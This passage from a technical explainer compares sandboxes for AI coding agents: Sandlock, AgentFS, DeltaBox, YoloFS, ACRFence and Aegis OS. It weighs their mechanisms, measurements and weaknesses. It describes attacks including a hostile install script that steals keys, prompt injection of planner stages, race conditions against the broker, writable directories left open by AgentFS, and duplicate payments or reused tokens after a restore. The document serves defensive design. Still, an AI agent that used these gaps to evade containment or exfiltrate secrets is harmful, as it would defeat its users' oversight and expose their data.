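| Which web addresses it may request, and by which method | A proxy to which the broker redirects the connection |
| Whether starting a new program should change the rules | Broker, using a function that the agent program supplies |
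| Whether file changes reach the real files | Broker, or a separate filesystem |

TCP is the protocol under most web traffic, and UDP is a simpler one that carries most name lookups.

Fixed rules are not enough because nobody knows in advance what an agent will run. Wang and Zheng give the example of npm, the JavaScript package manager. Installing packages requires network access and write access to the project's dependencies, but the tests that run afterwards should have neither. One set of rules for both steps would have to permit whatever either step needs. But starting the test runner requires a system call, so a broker that monitors system calls can withdraw network access at that point.

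### Starting a command

The project's README, in a copy at ecosyste.ms (2026), lists the start-up steps. Leaving out optional ones, they are:

1. Sandlock forks, which means that its process makes a copy of itself. The original (the parent) will run the broker, and the copy (the child) will become the command.
2. The child sets a flag that prevents it and its descendants from gaining privileges by starting a more powerful program.
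3. The child applies the Landlock rules to itself.
4. The child installs the seccomp filter and gives the parent a descriptor through which the kernel will report suspended calls.
5. The parent starts the broker and signals that it is ready. The child waits for this signal.
6. The child closes the descriptors it inherited, apart from standard input, output and errors, and starts the command.

Only Sandlock's own code runs before the last step, so the command never runs without its limits. Closing the descriptors matters because if a descriptor for a private file were left open by accident, the command would have access that Landlock wouldn't have granted.

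Sandlock refuses to run if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old, so in practice it needs Linux 6.12 or later. This is less convenient than Salaün's advice to apply whatever the kernel offers, but it seems right for a sandbox around hostile code, because users can rely on a known minimum of protection whenever a command starts.

### One connection, step by step

When the install script tries to connect to a server, it makes the system call `connect`, whose arguments include a pointer to the server's address. A seccomp filter can't follow the pointer, so Sandlock's filter passes the call to the broker. The Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes this mechanism, called user notification.

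The kernel suspends the thread that made the call and sends the broker a notification. (A thread is one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run at once, all sharing its memory.) The notification contains the call's number and arguments, the thread's identifier, and a cookie, which is a number unique to this notification. The broker follows the pointer and copies the address from the script's memory into its own.

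Before using the copy, the broker checks with the kernel that the cookie is still valid. The thread may have ended and Linux may have given its identifier to an unrelated process, in which case the broker has read the wrong program's memory. A signal may also have interrupted the call, allowing the script to carry on and overwrite the address. Linux man-pages therefore prescribes this check after every read of the process's memory, before the broker uses what it read.

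The broker then checks its copy of the address against the allowlist. If the address isn't there, the broker returns an error, which the script receives as a failed connection. Otherwise, the broker obtains a duplicate of the script's socket descriptor and uses it to connect to the copied address. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the script's socket is now connected. The broker reports success, and the kernel returns that result to the script without running the original call.

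If the broker instead told the kernel to continue with the original call, which would be simpler, the kernel would read the address from the script's memory a second time. Only the calling thread is suspended, so another thread could change the address after the broker checked it, and the kernel would then connect to a server the broker had not approved. The J2 sandbox copied arguments into protected memory to prevent this check-to-use race. Sandlock avoids it by delegation, as Ostia did.

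Sandlock's handling of connections fits the intended use of user notification described in the manual page, in which a process with more privilege performs actions for one with less. The broker has the user's full authority and acts for the child, which has less. The page also states that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy", and Sandlock's network rules look very much like one, but this warning rests on the race that arises when a call continues. Sandlock avoids that race only for calls that the broker carries out itself, so a future version that checked an address and then let the call continue would be open to it again.

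The broker intercepts the system call, so programs need no special support for it. Plain ssh and most database drivers can't use Claude Code's proxy, but under Sandlock they call `connect` as usual and reach any server the rules allow.

Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, at start-up, and uses the resulting addresses for the whole run. This prevents the race over changing addresses that OpenAI acknowledges in Codex. But it also means that the user has to list every host by its full name, and that a long-running command may lose contact with a service that moves to a new address.

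If a policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without the broker. Wang and Zheng send all permitted UDP traffic through the broker because Landlock didn't cover UDP in the kernel they used. But Salaün lists Landlock rules for UDP ports as of October 2026, so on a recent kernel Sandlock could enforce port-only UDP policies in the kernel too.

### Inspecting a command's arguments

The broker can connect a socket on another process's behalf, but it can't start a program that way, because the new program has to replace the old one inside the calling process. So the kernel must run the original call and read the program's arguments from memory again.

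Before reading those arguments or letting the call continue, Sandlock instead freezes everything that could change them, which means the process's other threads and any other process that might share its memory. It does this with ptrace, the interface debuggers use to control programs. To include new processes in the freeze, Sandlock also traces each fork and registers the new process before it can run any of its own code. Some Linux systems restrict ptrace, and Sandlock won't start the program if it can't freeze the processes.

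The agent program can supply a function that decides whether to allow each intercepted call, but Sandlock doesn't pass file names to that function. Checking names there would allow the same kind of race, so rules based on names belong in Landlock, which checks the file that the kernel actually opens.

Even when arguments can't change, they are weak evidence of what a program will do. A rule that looks for the download tool curl won't catch a renamed copy or a few lines of Python that do the same job. Wang and Zheng treat arguments as a sign that a task has entered a new phase. In their example, the function flags the use of curl for later review, but the real protection is that it also cuts off the network for the rest of the run. An example in the README at ecosyste.ms denies any command that mentions curl. A developer who copied only that rule would block legitimate uses of curl and do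 little to stop an attacker.

The function can also loosen the rules, since the README lists operations that grant access to network addresses and paths during a run. Whoever writes the function is therefore writing part of the security mechanism. It would be a mistake to let the model's output decide when to call those operations.

### Rules for individual web requests

Sandlock can restrict web requests by method, host and path, which allows narrower rules than an allowlist of servers. The method is the type of request, such as GET, which normally retrieves something, or POST, which sends data. A user could allow GET requests to a documentation site and POST requests to only one function of a model provider's service.

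To apply these rules, the broker redirects the command's connection to a proxy on the same machine. The proxy reads the start of each request and forwards the request if a rule permits it. This is enough for unencrypted traffic.

Most web traffic is encrypted so that nothing between the program and the server can read it, including Sandlock's proxy. A program confirms that it has reached the right server by checking the server's certificate, which must be signed by an authority the program trusts. The user can create a private authority for the sandbox and add its certificate to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. The program will then accept the proxy's own certificate for the requested site. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and makes a separate encrypted connection to the real server.

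Without the added certificate, Sandlock doesn't inspect encrypted connections, so a command can send any request to a server the user has allowed on port 443. Rules about paths may therefore give less protection than they appear to if the user separately opens port 443.

Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities will reject the proxy's certificate until someone configures them to accept it. The proxy can also read passwords and keys in the requests it decrypts, so a flaw in it would expose more than a flaw in a proxy that only relays encrypted data. The rules also don't depend on whose account a request uses. In the attack on Claude Cowork, they could have blocked all uploads but couldn't have distinguished the attacker's key from the user's. A GET request can also carry stolen data in its URL.

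### Separating private data from the network

One sandbox around a whole task can't separate the three parts of the lethal trifecta if the task needs all of them. Sandlock lets a developer divide the task into stages, each in its own sandbox, and connect them with pipes, which are one-way channels that carry the output of one process to the input of the next.

In one arrangement from the README, a planner writes a short program and an executor runs it. The planner can't read the private data, while the executor can read it but has no network access. If an attacker has influenced the planner, the program may make the executor collect every secret it can find, but the executor can't send them to the attacker's server. The kernel and the broker enforce this separation, so it holds even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

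The same approach can keep untrusted content away from the network. Wang and Zheng present Sandlock as a foundation for designs such as CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern, which separate the part of an agent that reads untrusted material from the part that can act. Those designs depend on something enforcing the separation, and an ordinary agent program that runs everything under one account doesn't enforce it.

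Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but doesn't check the data that passes through the pipes between stages. If the executor's output goes to a third stage with network access, the executor can include the private data in its output, and the third stage may send it over the network. A hostile stage can also write text that misleads a model in a later stage. The developer has to divide the task so that no chain of pipes leads from the private data to the network, and Sandlock can't check whether the division achieves this. Some tasks may not allow such a division, for example when an agent must read private email to answer it.

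### Capturing changes to files

Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to the project. In the default method, the broker intercepts the system calls that open, create, delete and rename files, and sends all changes to a separate directory. When the command reads a file, the broker looks in that directory first and then in the real project. When the command lists a directory, the broker merges the entries from both places. The next section explains how such layers work, including how they record deletions.

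When the command finishes, Sandlock can commit the changes, discard them, or keep them aside for inspection. A dry run lists the files that the command added, modified or deleted and then discards the changes. By default, according to the README, Sandlock commits when the command succeeds and discards when it fails. This is a sensible way to clean up after a broken build, but it doesn't protect against a hostile install script. The script can leave its handoff file and let the installation finish normally, and Sandlock will then copy the file into the project. Someone who wants protection from that has to keep the changes aside and inspect them before committing.

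The broker takes part in every intercepted file operation, which slows down commands that handle many files. Sandlock's alternative is BranchFS, a copy-on-write filesystem by the same authors. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes its design for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets a branch, its own private version of the project. The first successful attempt commits its branch, and BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from files that are now out of date. While branches exist, BranchFS refuses writes to the version they came from, so a commit never has to merge conflicting edits.

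BranchFS uses FUSE, a Linux interface that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem. When a command first modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch, and later reads and writes use the copy. Copying whole files is simple, and most files in a software project are small, but it is wasteful for a large database. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

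In its standard mode, BranchFS read files at 19% of the ordinary filesystem's speed. A faster mode, which lets the kernel read unmodified files directly, reached 82%. Writing was slightly faster than normal, but only because BranchFS ignores a program's requests to force data to disk until the commit. A power failure before then could lose data that should already have been on disk.

According to Wang and Zheng, a symbolic link in a branch leads to the real file if it points to an absolute path outside the branch. BranchFS would neither copy that file nor hold back a change to it, so containment still depends on Landlock forbidding writes there. BranchFS also can't store some special files, and copying a file that has several names breaks the hard links between them.

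Neither method can take back a network message. Wang and Zheng suggest that Sandlock's proxy could hold outgoing web requests until somebody commits the stage that made them. That could work when the command doesn't need a reply, such as when it posts a message, but an installer can't wait until the end of its run to download the package it is installing.

### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. It added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a trivial command. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The difference matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

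Another Sandlock test used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in the sandbox, compared with 75,500 outside it, and was slightly faster on reads in the sandbox. Both differences are within the variation between runs. The README at ecosyste.ms reports an earlier or separate measurement at 97.1% of normal speed. The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel handled nearly everything and the broker had almost nothing to do after the database started. The test therefore confirms that kernel rules add little overhead, but it gives little information about the broker's overhead.

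A separate test measured the delay the broker adds. Two sandboxed programs exchanged 256-byte messages, with the broker handling every send. A request and its reply took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without the sandbox, so the broker added about 35. The slowest 1% of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without the sandbox. The added delay is negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. A test suite that sends 10,000 small queries to a database would take about a third of a second longer at that rate.

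Wang and Zheng ran ten security checks, and Sandlock followed its policy in all of them. Four tested reading and writing inside and outside the permitted directories, and two tested connections to a permitted and a forbidden server. Two more tested whether one stage of a pipeline could read a private directory while another couldn't. The last two tested whether Sandlock enforced its limits on processes and memory.

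These checks show that the rules work when a program makes a straightforward request. They don't measure resistance to attack, because none of the ten tested an attempt to get around a rule, such as winning a race against the broker, sending it malformed data, or reaching a forbidden resource through a permitted one. Sandlock's arguments about races are careful and follow the kernel's documentation, but they rest on the design rather than on tests.

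An attacker might target local services. According to the README, Sandlock uses Landlock to block connections to abstract Unix sockets outside the sandbox. These local sockets have a name but no file. Many services use sockets that do have a file, and Salaün says Landlock could first restrict connections to those in version 9 of its interface. The test machine had version 7, so Landlock alone wouldn't stop the install script from contacting these services there.

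Sandlock's limits on memory and processes are also weak in some cases. Linux normally enforces such limits through cgroups, which an administrator usually has to set up, so Sandlock has the broker count the relevant system calls instead. This count misses some kinds of memory growth. Wang and Zheng consider it good enough for buggy code but recommend cgroups against a program that deliberately tries to use up the machine's resources.

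Besides kernel flaws, Sandlock's threat model excludes attackers who already have administrator rights, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's shared resources, and side channels, which leak information through indirect effects such as timing. For hostile programs from different customers on one machine, the Sandlock paper recommends a microVM, a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and starts quickly.

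The model also assumes that the broker is sound. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. It is much smaller than a kernel but larger than Ostia, and its broker must interpret addresses, arguments and web requests that an attacker may have written. The README shows one way to limit the damage from a flaw in the broker, which is to run it inside a second Sandlock sandbox that uses only kernel rules. An attacker who took over the broker would still be subject to the outer sandbox's rules.

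Finally, Wang and Zheng trust the agent program that starts the commands. An agent program can restrict itself with Landlock after it starts, which would cover built-in tools like those that Claude Code runs outside its sandbox. But it can't then put itself under the broker, because the broker has to run in a separate parent process. Rules that depend on a server's name or a web request therefore apply only to the commands the agent launches, unless the user starts the whole agent under Sandlock.

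## AgentFS: writing to a layer over the real files

AgentFS, an open-source project from the database company Turso, also keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. It does this with a filesystem, whereas Sandlock by default intercepts system calls. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, a post that the blog index Plushcap (2025) dates to December 31, 2025, introduced the command `agentfs run`. Running `agentfs run claude` in a project directory starts Claude Code on what looks like the ordinary project, but the agent's edits go to a separate layer.

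### The base, the delta and the merged view

An overlay filesystem combines two layers into one view. The base layer is the real project directory, which the overlay reads but never changes. The delta layer holds the agent's changes. AgentFS keeps the delta layer in SQLite, a single-file database, so a developer can query the changes or move them to another machine.

Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* gives a rule for each operation:

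- To read a file, AgentFS looks in the delta first, and then in the base if the delta has no entry for it.
- When the agent first writes to a file from the base, AgentFS copies the whole file into the delta and changes the copy.
- A new file goes straight into the delta.
- When the agent deletes a file from the base, AgentFS records a whiteout in the delta, which is a marker that hides the file. Without it, the next lookup would find nothing in the delta, continue to the base and bring the deleted file back.
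- A rename counts as deleting the old name and creating the new one.

Suppose a project has 1,000 files. The agent edits `app.py`, `config.json` and `tests.py`, and deletes `notes.md`.

| Files | Base layer | Delta layer | Merged view | List of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 996 untouched files | Original | Nothing | Original | Not listed |
| `app.py`, `config.json`, `tests.py` | Original | Full edited copy | Edited copy | Modified |
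| `notes.md` | Original | Whiteout | Absent | Deleted |

The agent sees 999 files. The developer's editor, running outside the session, still shows all 1,000 unchanged. The developer can join the session from a second terminal to see the agent's version, and `agentfs diff` lists the four differences.

To discard the work, the developer deletes the session's database, which removes the three copies and the whiteout. The real files need no repair. To keep the work, the developer applies the changes by hand or with a script. In this example, that means copying three files over the originals and deleting `notes.md`. A script that copied files but ignored whiteouts would leave `notes.md` in place.

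The delta stays small if the agent changes small files. In Turso's example, a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs about 1 MB of extra space. But as in BranchFS, a small edit to a large file adds a full copy of the file to the delta.

The developer can also edit the base while the agent is working. The agent sees edits to any of the 996 untouched files, because it still reads those from the base. But it continues to see its own copy of `app.py` even if the developer changes that file, and copying the agent's version back later would overwrite the developer's edit. BranchFS prevents this by refusing writes to the base while branches exist.

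Turso's *Agentic Coding* recommends another way to keep the work, which is to ask the agent to commit it to a new git branch and push the branch to the shared repository. The developer then reviews the branch there without copying anything back. But the push takes effect outside the delta, so deleting the session doesn't remove the branch. The push also requires network access and a credential that can write to the repository.

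### Comparison with a git worktree

Many developers separate their agents with git worktrees. A worktree is an additional working directory attached to the same repository, usually with a different branch checked out. Each agent gets its own copy of the project's files, and the developer can compare and merge the results with familiar tools.

The AgentFS README correctly points out that this separation is purely a convention. The agent's process still runs with the developer's permissions, so a wrong path in a command can change the original directory or anything else the developer can write to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) adds that git keeps its history in an ordinary directory, which an agent can delete or overwrite. Worktrees share that history, so damage from one affects the others.

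If git tracks all 1,000 files in the example, it writes out all of them for a new worktree, while AgentFS stores three. Files that git ignores, such as installed packages and local settings, are missing from a new worktree but visible through an overlay.

### What `agentfs run` confines

On Linux, AgentFS uses FUSE for the overlay and places the agent in new user and mount namespaces. It makes most of the filesystem read-only and mounts the overlay on the current directory. On macOS, FUSE would require a third-party kernel extension, so AgentFS serves the overlay through NFS, a file-sharing protocol that macOS already supports. A Seatbelt profile blocks writes outside the overlay.

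The AgentFS README claims that this isolation is system-wide and that an agent cannot bypass it. The design supports this claim for ordinary writes to the project directory, because every program in the session reaches those files through the overlay. The limits also apply to the whole agent program, including the built-in tools and hooks that Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't cover.

But some writes go directly to the real files. When a developer starts Claude Code this way, several locations in the home directory stay writable, including `.claude`, `.local` and `.npm`. On Linux, so do `/tmp`, `/dev`, `/proc` and `/sys`, subject to ordinary permissions. Claude Code's settings in `.claude` can define hooks, and `.local` often contains programs that the developer runs. The hostile install script could leave a handoff file in either place without it appearing in the list of differences. Turso's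 *CLI Reference* lists an option that removes the default writable directories, though the agent may then be unable to save its own state.

AgentFS restricts reads and network access even less. The macOS profile allows all file reads, and the Linux version leaves the rest of the disk readable. Turso describes no network limit on either system, and no command option adds one. The install script can therefore read the developer's private key, send it to the attacker and make requests to local services. The mount stops the script from deleting most files outside the project, and a handoff file inside the project stays in the delta until the developer applies it.

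So the claim is true only of changes to the project, not of isolation in general. Elsewhere, the AgentFS README is more modest. It suggests running the agent in a Docker Sandbox for security and using AgentFS inside it to manage files and keep records. It also acknowledges that bubblewrap can provide similar file isolation, and says the main advantage of AgentFS is a lasting database of changes that people can query. That seems a fair description of what the overlay adds.

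### Restoring files and running programs together

Discarding a whole session undoes all of its file changes, but an agent may need to undo only its last command, or return to an earlier point and try something else. Restoring the files may not be enough, because a running program can still have the contents from before the restore in memory.

In *DeltaBox* (May 2026), Dong, Du and colleagues describe a sandbox that saves and restores files and process memory together. It is designed for agents that search through many possible solutions and often backtrack, and it also suits training, where many copies of an agent start from the same state. They found that each step of such a search changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file state and 12.2% of process memory, so copying everything at each step is mostly wasted work.

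DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the current writable layer and putting an empty one on top. It restores them by switching back to the earlier arrangement of layers. Linux's overlay filesystem fixes its layers when it is mounted, so Dong and colleagues extended it to let the layers change while programs have files open. On a suitable underlying filesystem, their version also copies only the 4 KB blocks that the agent changes, whereas AgentFS copies the whole file.

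DeltaBox saves the agent's memory by copying its process and keeping the copy frozen. To restore it, DeltaBox makes a new running copy from the frozen one. The new copy shares the frozen copy's memory and duplicates a page only when that page changes. DeltaBox also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it has to drop the frozen copy to free memory. Restoring from the frozen copy is faster, but it works only if the process has a single thread when DeltaBox copies it. Otherwise, DeltaBox restores from disk.

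Dong and colleagues replayed recorded searches by an agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. They compared DeltaBox with two systems that save whole virtual machines:

| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox took 9.29 milliseconds to restore from disk. It saves while the agent waits for the language model, without noticeably delaying the agent. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of a search's total time with DeltaBox and over 40% with each of the other two.

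DeltaBox, however, isolates attempts less than CubeSandbox and E2B do. Those two usually run each attempt in its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs a task's attempts as separate processes in a single virtual machine. The processes share a kernel, a network proxy and any files outside the task's repository, none of which DeltaBox restores. This is reasonable for one agent exploring alternatives but would be a poor way to separate hostile programs. The measurements cover speed, and a further 61 checks cover whether the filesystem behaved correctly, but neither tested containment.

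### Reviewing and undoing changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues designed the YoloFS filesystem to protect against mistakes and some attacks. They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting files was the main harm in 44% of the 207, deletion in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The reports came mostly from GitHub issues, so the percentages reflect what people complain about rather than how often agents cause harm. Still, they suggest that undoing file changes would help with most of the damage users notice.

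YoloFS covers the whole filesystem visible to the agent's commands, while AgentFS covers only the current directory. YoloFS stages changes, holding them in a separate store until the user commits or aborts them, which the agent cannot do. The kernel keeps a table of where the current version of each changed path is stored, and adds each change to a journal. Renaming a large file changes the table without copying any data, whereas Linux's overlay filesystem would normally copy the whole file.

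After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees a change it didn't expect, it can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned history, so the agent can reverse a mistaken undo and the user can later see what went wrong.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS has to allow or block the read before it happens. For any file or directory, the user can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or have YoloFS ask. When a command tries to access a path marked "ask", the kernel pauses the thread and YoloFS shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the operation. The home directory is marked "ask" by default, so the install script's attempt to read the private key would produce a prompt naming the key. This is much more informative than a request to approve a package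 manager command, although a tired user could still approve the read.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, for example when a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted it. YoloFS still held those changes so the user could reject them.

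The result shows that a list of effects can help a model catch its own mistakes. But there were only 11 tasks, and the projects had just 10 to 41 lines of code, so a bad change was easy to spot. A real installation might change thousands of files. In the three remaining cases, a user could have prevented the damage, but no human reviewers took part, so we don't know whether one would have.

Another test used 112 simple file operations. Claude Code completed 98% without YoloFS and 99% with it, while requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests per task and completed every task. The test program always chose "allow", so these figures measure how often users are interrupted, not how well they decide.

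YoloFS read and wrote a large file at nearly the same speed as the ordinary filesystem, with a difference of less than 2%. In a realistic session working on the Linux kernel's source code, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. But YoloFS adds 2,700 lines of code to the kernel, where a flaw can expose the whole machine, as the comparison of J2 and Ostia showed. AgentFS avoids that risk, but is slower in principle because the kernel has to pass file operations to an ordinary program.

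### Effects that discarding the layer cannot undo

An overlay can undo a change only if the change is in the delta. Much of what an agent does has effects elsewhere:

- If the agent reads a password, the password may already be in the model provider's logs or on an attacker's server. The only remedy is to change the password.
- If it sends an email or pushes a branch, other people may have read it or acted on it before anyone deletes it.
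- If it changes a remote database, the change stays on that server.
- If it asks a local service to do something, the service acts outside the session. A local database, for example, writes to its own files on the real disk, even though the request came from inside the overlay.

Discarding the agent's file changes can even make matters worse. Suppose an agent renames a column in a remote database and updates the project's code to match. If the developer then discards the code changes, the old code will query a column name that no longer exists.

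Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox restores nothing outside the sandbox, and they name three ways other systems could help. A remote service can support transactions, so changes take effect only when the agent's side confirms them. Something outside the sandbox can hold back a message until somebody accepts the work, as Wang and Zheng suggest for Sandlock's proxy. Or the agent can take a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. Each works only for some services, and compensation doesn't erase what happened in the meantime.

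### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also erases its memory of what it has done since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead the agent to repeat a payment.

In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a confirmation service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The agent framework restores the state from before the transfer. That state has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again.

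Banks and payment services have a standard protection against this. If a request carries the same reference as an earlier one, the service treats it as a retry and doesn't pay twice. An ordinary program can send the same reference each time, but a language model writes the request again after the restore and may generate a new reference, in which case the bank treats it as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000. Dong and colleagues assume that an agent can simply reissue operations that are safe to repeat, such as package downloads. Zheng and colleagues' example shows that a payment protected by a reference is safe to repeat only if the reference survives the restore.

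The test used Claude Code's interface running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. It doesn't show how often they happen in practice, because each restore point came just before the payment.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment when it still had the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the test, the second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used tokens.

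Zheng and colleagues also found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Most of the problems they highlight are repeated actions, such as emails sent twice, but in Google's ADK the problem is that rewinding the agent doesn't rewind outside systems. Some of the repeated actions come from ordinary retries or double starts rather than restores, so the survey doesn't show that restoring causes most of them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) later interrupted the agent framework LangGraph after it made a payment but before it recorded it, which led to a second payment under the same approval.

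The proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a broker between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible call, and after a restore a second language model would compare new calls with the log. If the agent repeated an earlier payment with a new reference, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. It would also warn the agent about credentials it had already used. Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be deceived. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab already returns saved replies so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

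The log used for the comparison has to survive the restore. AgentFS can record an agent's tool calls, but it keeps that record in the same database as the file changes. A developer who discards a session by deleting the database also deletes the record of any payment the agent made during that session.

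## Aegis OS: asking for approval when changes reach the real files

Aegis OS asks the user for a decision mainly at the commit, which AgentFS leaves to the developer. Zhao (2026) argues in *Aegis OS*, an October preprint, that an action inside a disposable copy of the project needs no permission because the user can discard the copy. Aegis should interrupt the user only for steps that discarding the copy can't reverse, mainly committing changes to the real files and sending data to an unapproved destination.

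Despite its name, Aegis OS is a program that runs on macOS or Linux, not an operating system. It runs outside the sandbox and acts as the broker. It uses MCP to give the agent its own tools for editing files, running commands and making web requests.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every command tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and describes an experiment on how well people check them. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session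 and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But the decline over a session is what fatigue would produce. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Even an attentive user often can't tell what a command will do. The prompt for a routine build command doesn't show which files a malicious dependency's script will read or change. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse, and that users had turned on automatic approval in 80. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, rates previews of changes among the most informative prompts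 but finds that most products show only the raw command. A commit prompt can show the changes because the command has already made them in the copy.

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with the classifier described in the section on Claude Code. In a comparison by Anthropic, which sells the classifier, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. A user could reasonably want both the classifier, which has to judge each action before it happens, and Aegis, which lets the action happen where it should do no damage.

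### Cloning the project

When a session starts, Aegis clones the project. A file has a record of its attributes, a list of the blocks that hold its data, and the blocks themselves. An ordinary copy duplicates all three. As The Eclectic Light Company's *APFS* (2024) explains for Apple's filesystem, a block-sharing clone duplicates only the record and the list, so both files refer to the same blocks. When the agent changes part of its file, the filesystem writes the new data to a new block and updates the agent's list, while the original's list still refers to the old block.

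An overlay like AgentFS's copies a whole file when the agent first changes it, while a clone needs new space only for the changed blocks. Because the clone is made at the start of the session, the agent doesn't see any edits the developer later makes to the original project until Aegis refreshes the clone.

Zhao cloned 1,000 files totaling 78.1 MB in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac. Apple's copy command took 99 milliseconds with cloning turned on, and creating a git worktree took 125 milliseconds. Aegis is faster because it clones a whole directory with one system call, which the macOS manual page *CLONEFILE(2)* says is "strongly discouraged". The manual recommends a different function for directories.

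Linux clones one file at a time. According to Arch Linux's *FICLONE(2const)*, both files must be on the same filesystem, and that filesystem must support shared blocks. On btrfs, which supports shared blocks, Aegis took 15.6 milliseconds and the ordinary copy command took 9.9. Ext4 doesn't support them, so Aegis had to copy all the data, which took 35.1 milliseconds. These times are all short compared with the half second or more that a model takes to reply. The saving in disk space may matter more to someone running several agents. Ten agents on the Mac, each changing 25 files, needed 19.5 MB instead of 781.2 MB.

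The clone leaves out git's own directory and large generated ones, such as the directory where npm installs packages. Aegis also keeps a baseline, a record of the project as it was when the session began, which it needs later for the merge.

### Working in the copy

The agent can now edit files, compile and run tests without prompts. Aegis runs each command under Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. The command can write to the cloned project and a few private directories, and its network traffic has to go through Aegis's proxy. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile blocks reads from a list of common credential locations. On Linux, Aegis hides the entire home directory except for selected development tools, so it also protects keys stored in unusual places there.

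The hostile install script in the example can't read the private key in the home directory, send data to the attacker's unlisted server or delete files outside the copy. A request to a local service is harder to rule out. The macOS profile blocks Apple Events and connections to other local ports, but it doesn't yet cover some requests to macOS's own program-launching services, which Zhao leaves for future work. On Linux, the sandbox's read-only view of the disk can include other programs' socket files. Aegis protects its own sockets with a random token, but another service may accept the script's request.

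All of this depends on the agent using Aegis's tools. Connecting Aegis to Claude Code adds new tools but doesn't remove the built-in ones, which can still change the real project. Zhao therefore assumes that the user has disabled the agent's unconfined tools, or that a hook intercepts calls to them. The paper describes such a hook in detail for Google's agent Antigravity. The hook blocks built-in file edits and shell commands in the project and returns a message naming the Aegis tool to use instead. The paper gives no comparable detail for Claude Code or Codex, so their users should check that the built-in tools are disabled or intercepted. If one is neither, the agent can change the real files without a commit, and Aegis no longer provides complete mediation.

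### Requests that need a secret

Suppose the agent has to read and answer issues in a company's GitHub repository. Aegis gives it a placeholder for the access token, as Claude Code's masking does. The proxy substitutes the real token only if three parts of the request match the rule for that secret:

- the host, here GitHub's programming interface;
- the method, here GET or POST;
- the path, which has to begin with the company's own repositories.

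The same token would usually also let its holder delete things or publish text under the user's account, and a rule that checked only the host would allow those uses. Aegis's rule also checks the path, so the proxy refuses a request to publish elsewhere on GitHub. Before checking the path, the proxy converts it to its standard form, because a path can be written so that it appears to start in one place but leads to another.

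The proxy also searches web addresses and the first 64 KiB of request bodies for known secrets and common key formats. This catches a private key pasted into an issue, but Zhao acknowledges that it misses encoded text and ordinary source code. An agent allowed to post issues can therefore still publish the company's code in one. For the proxy to inspect encrypted traffic, the user has to make programs trust its certificate, as with Sandlock.

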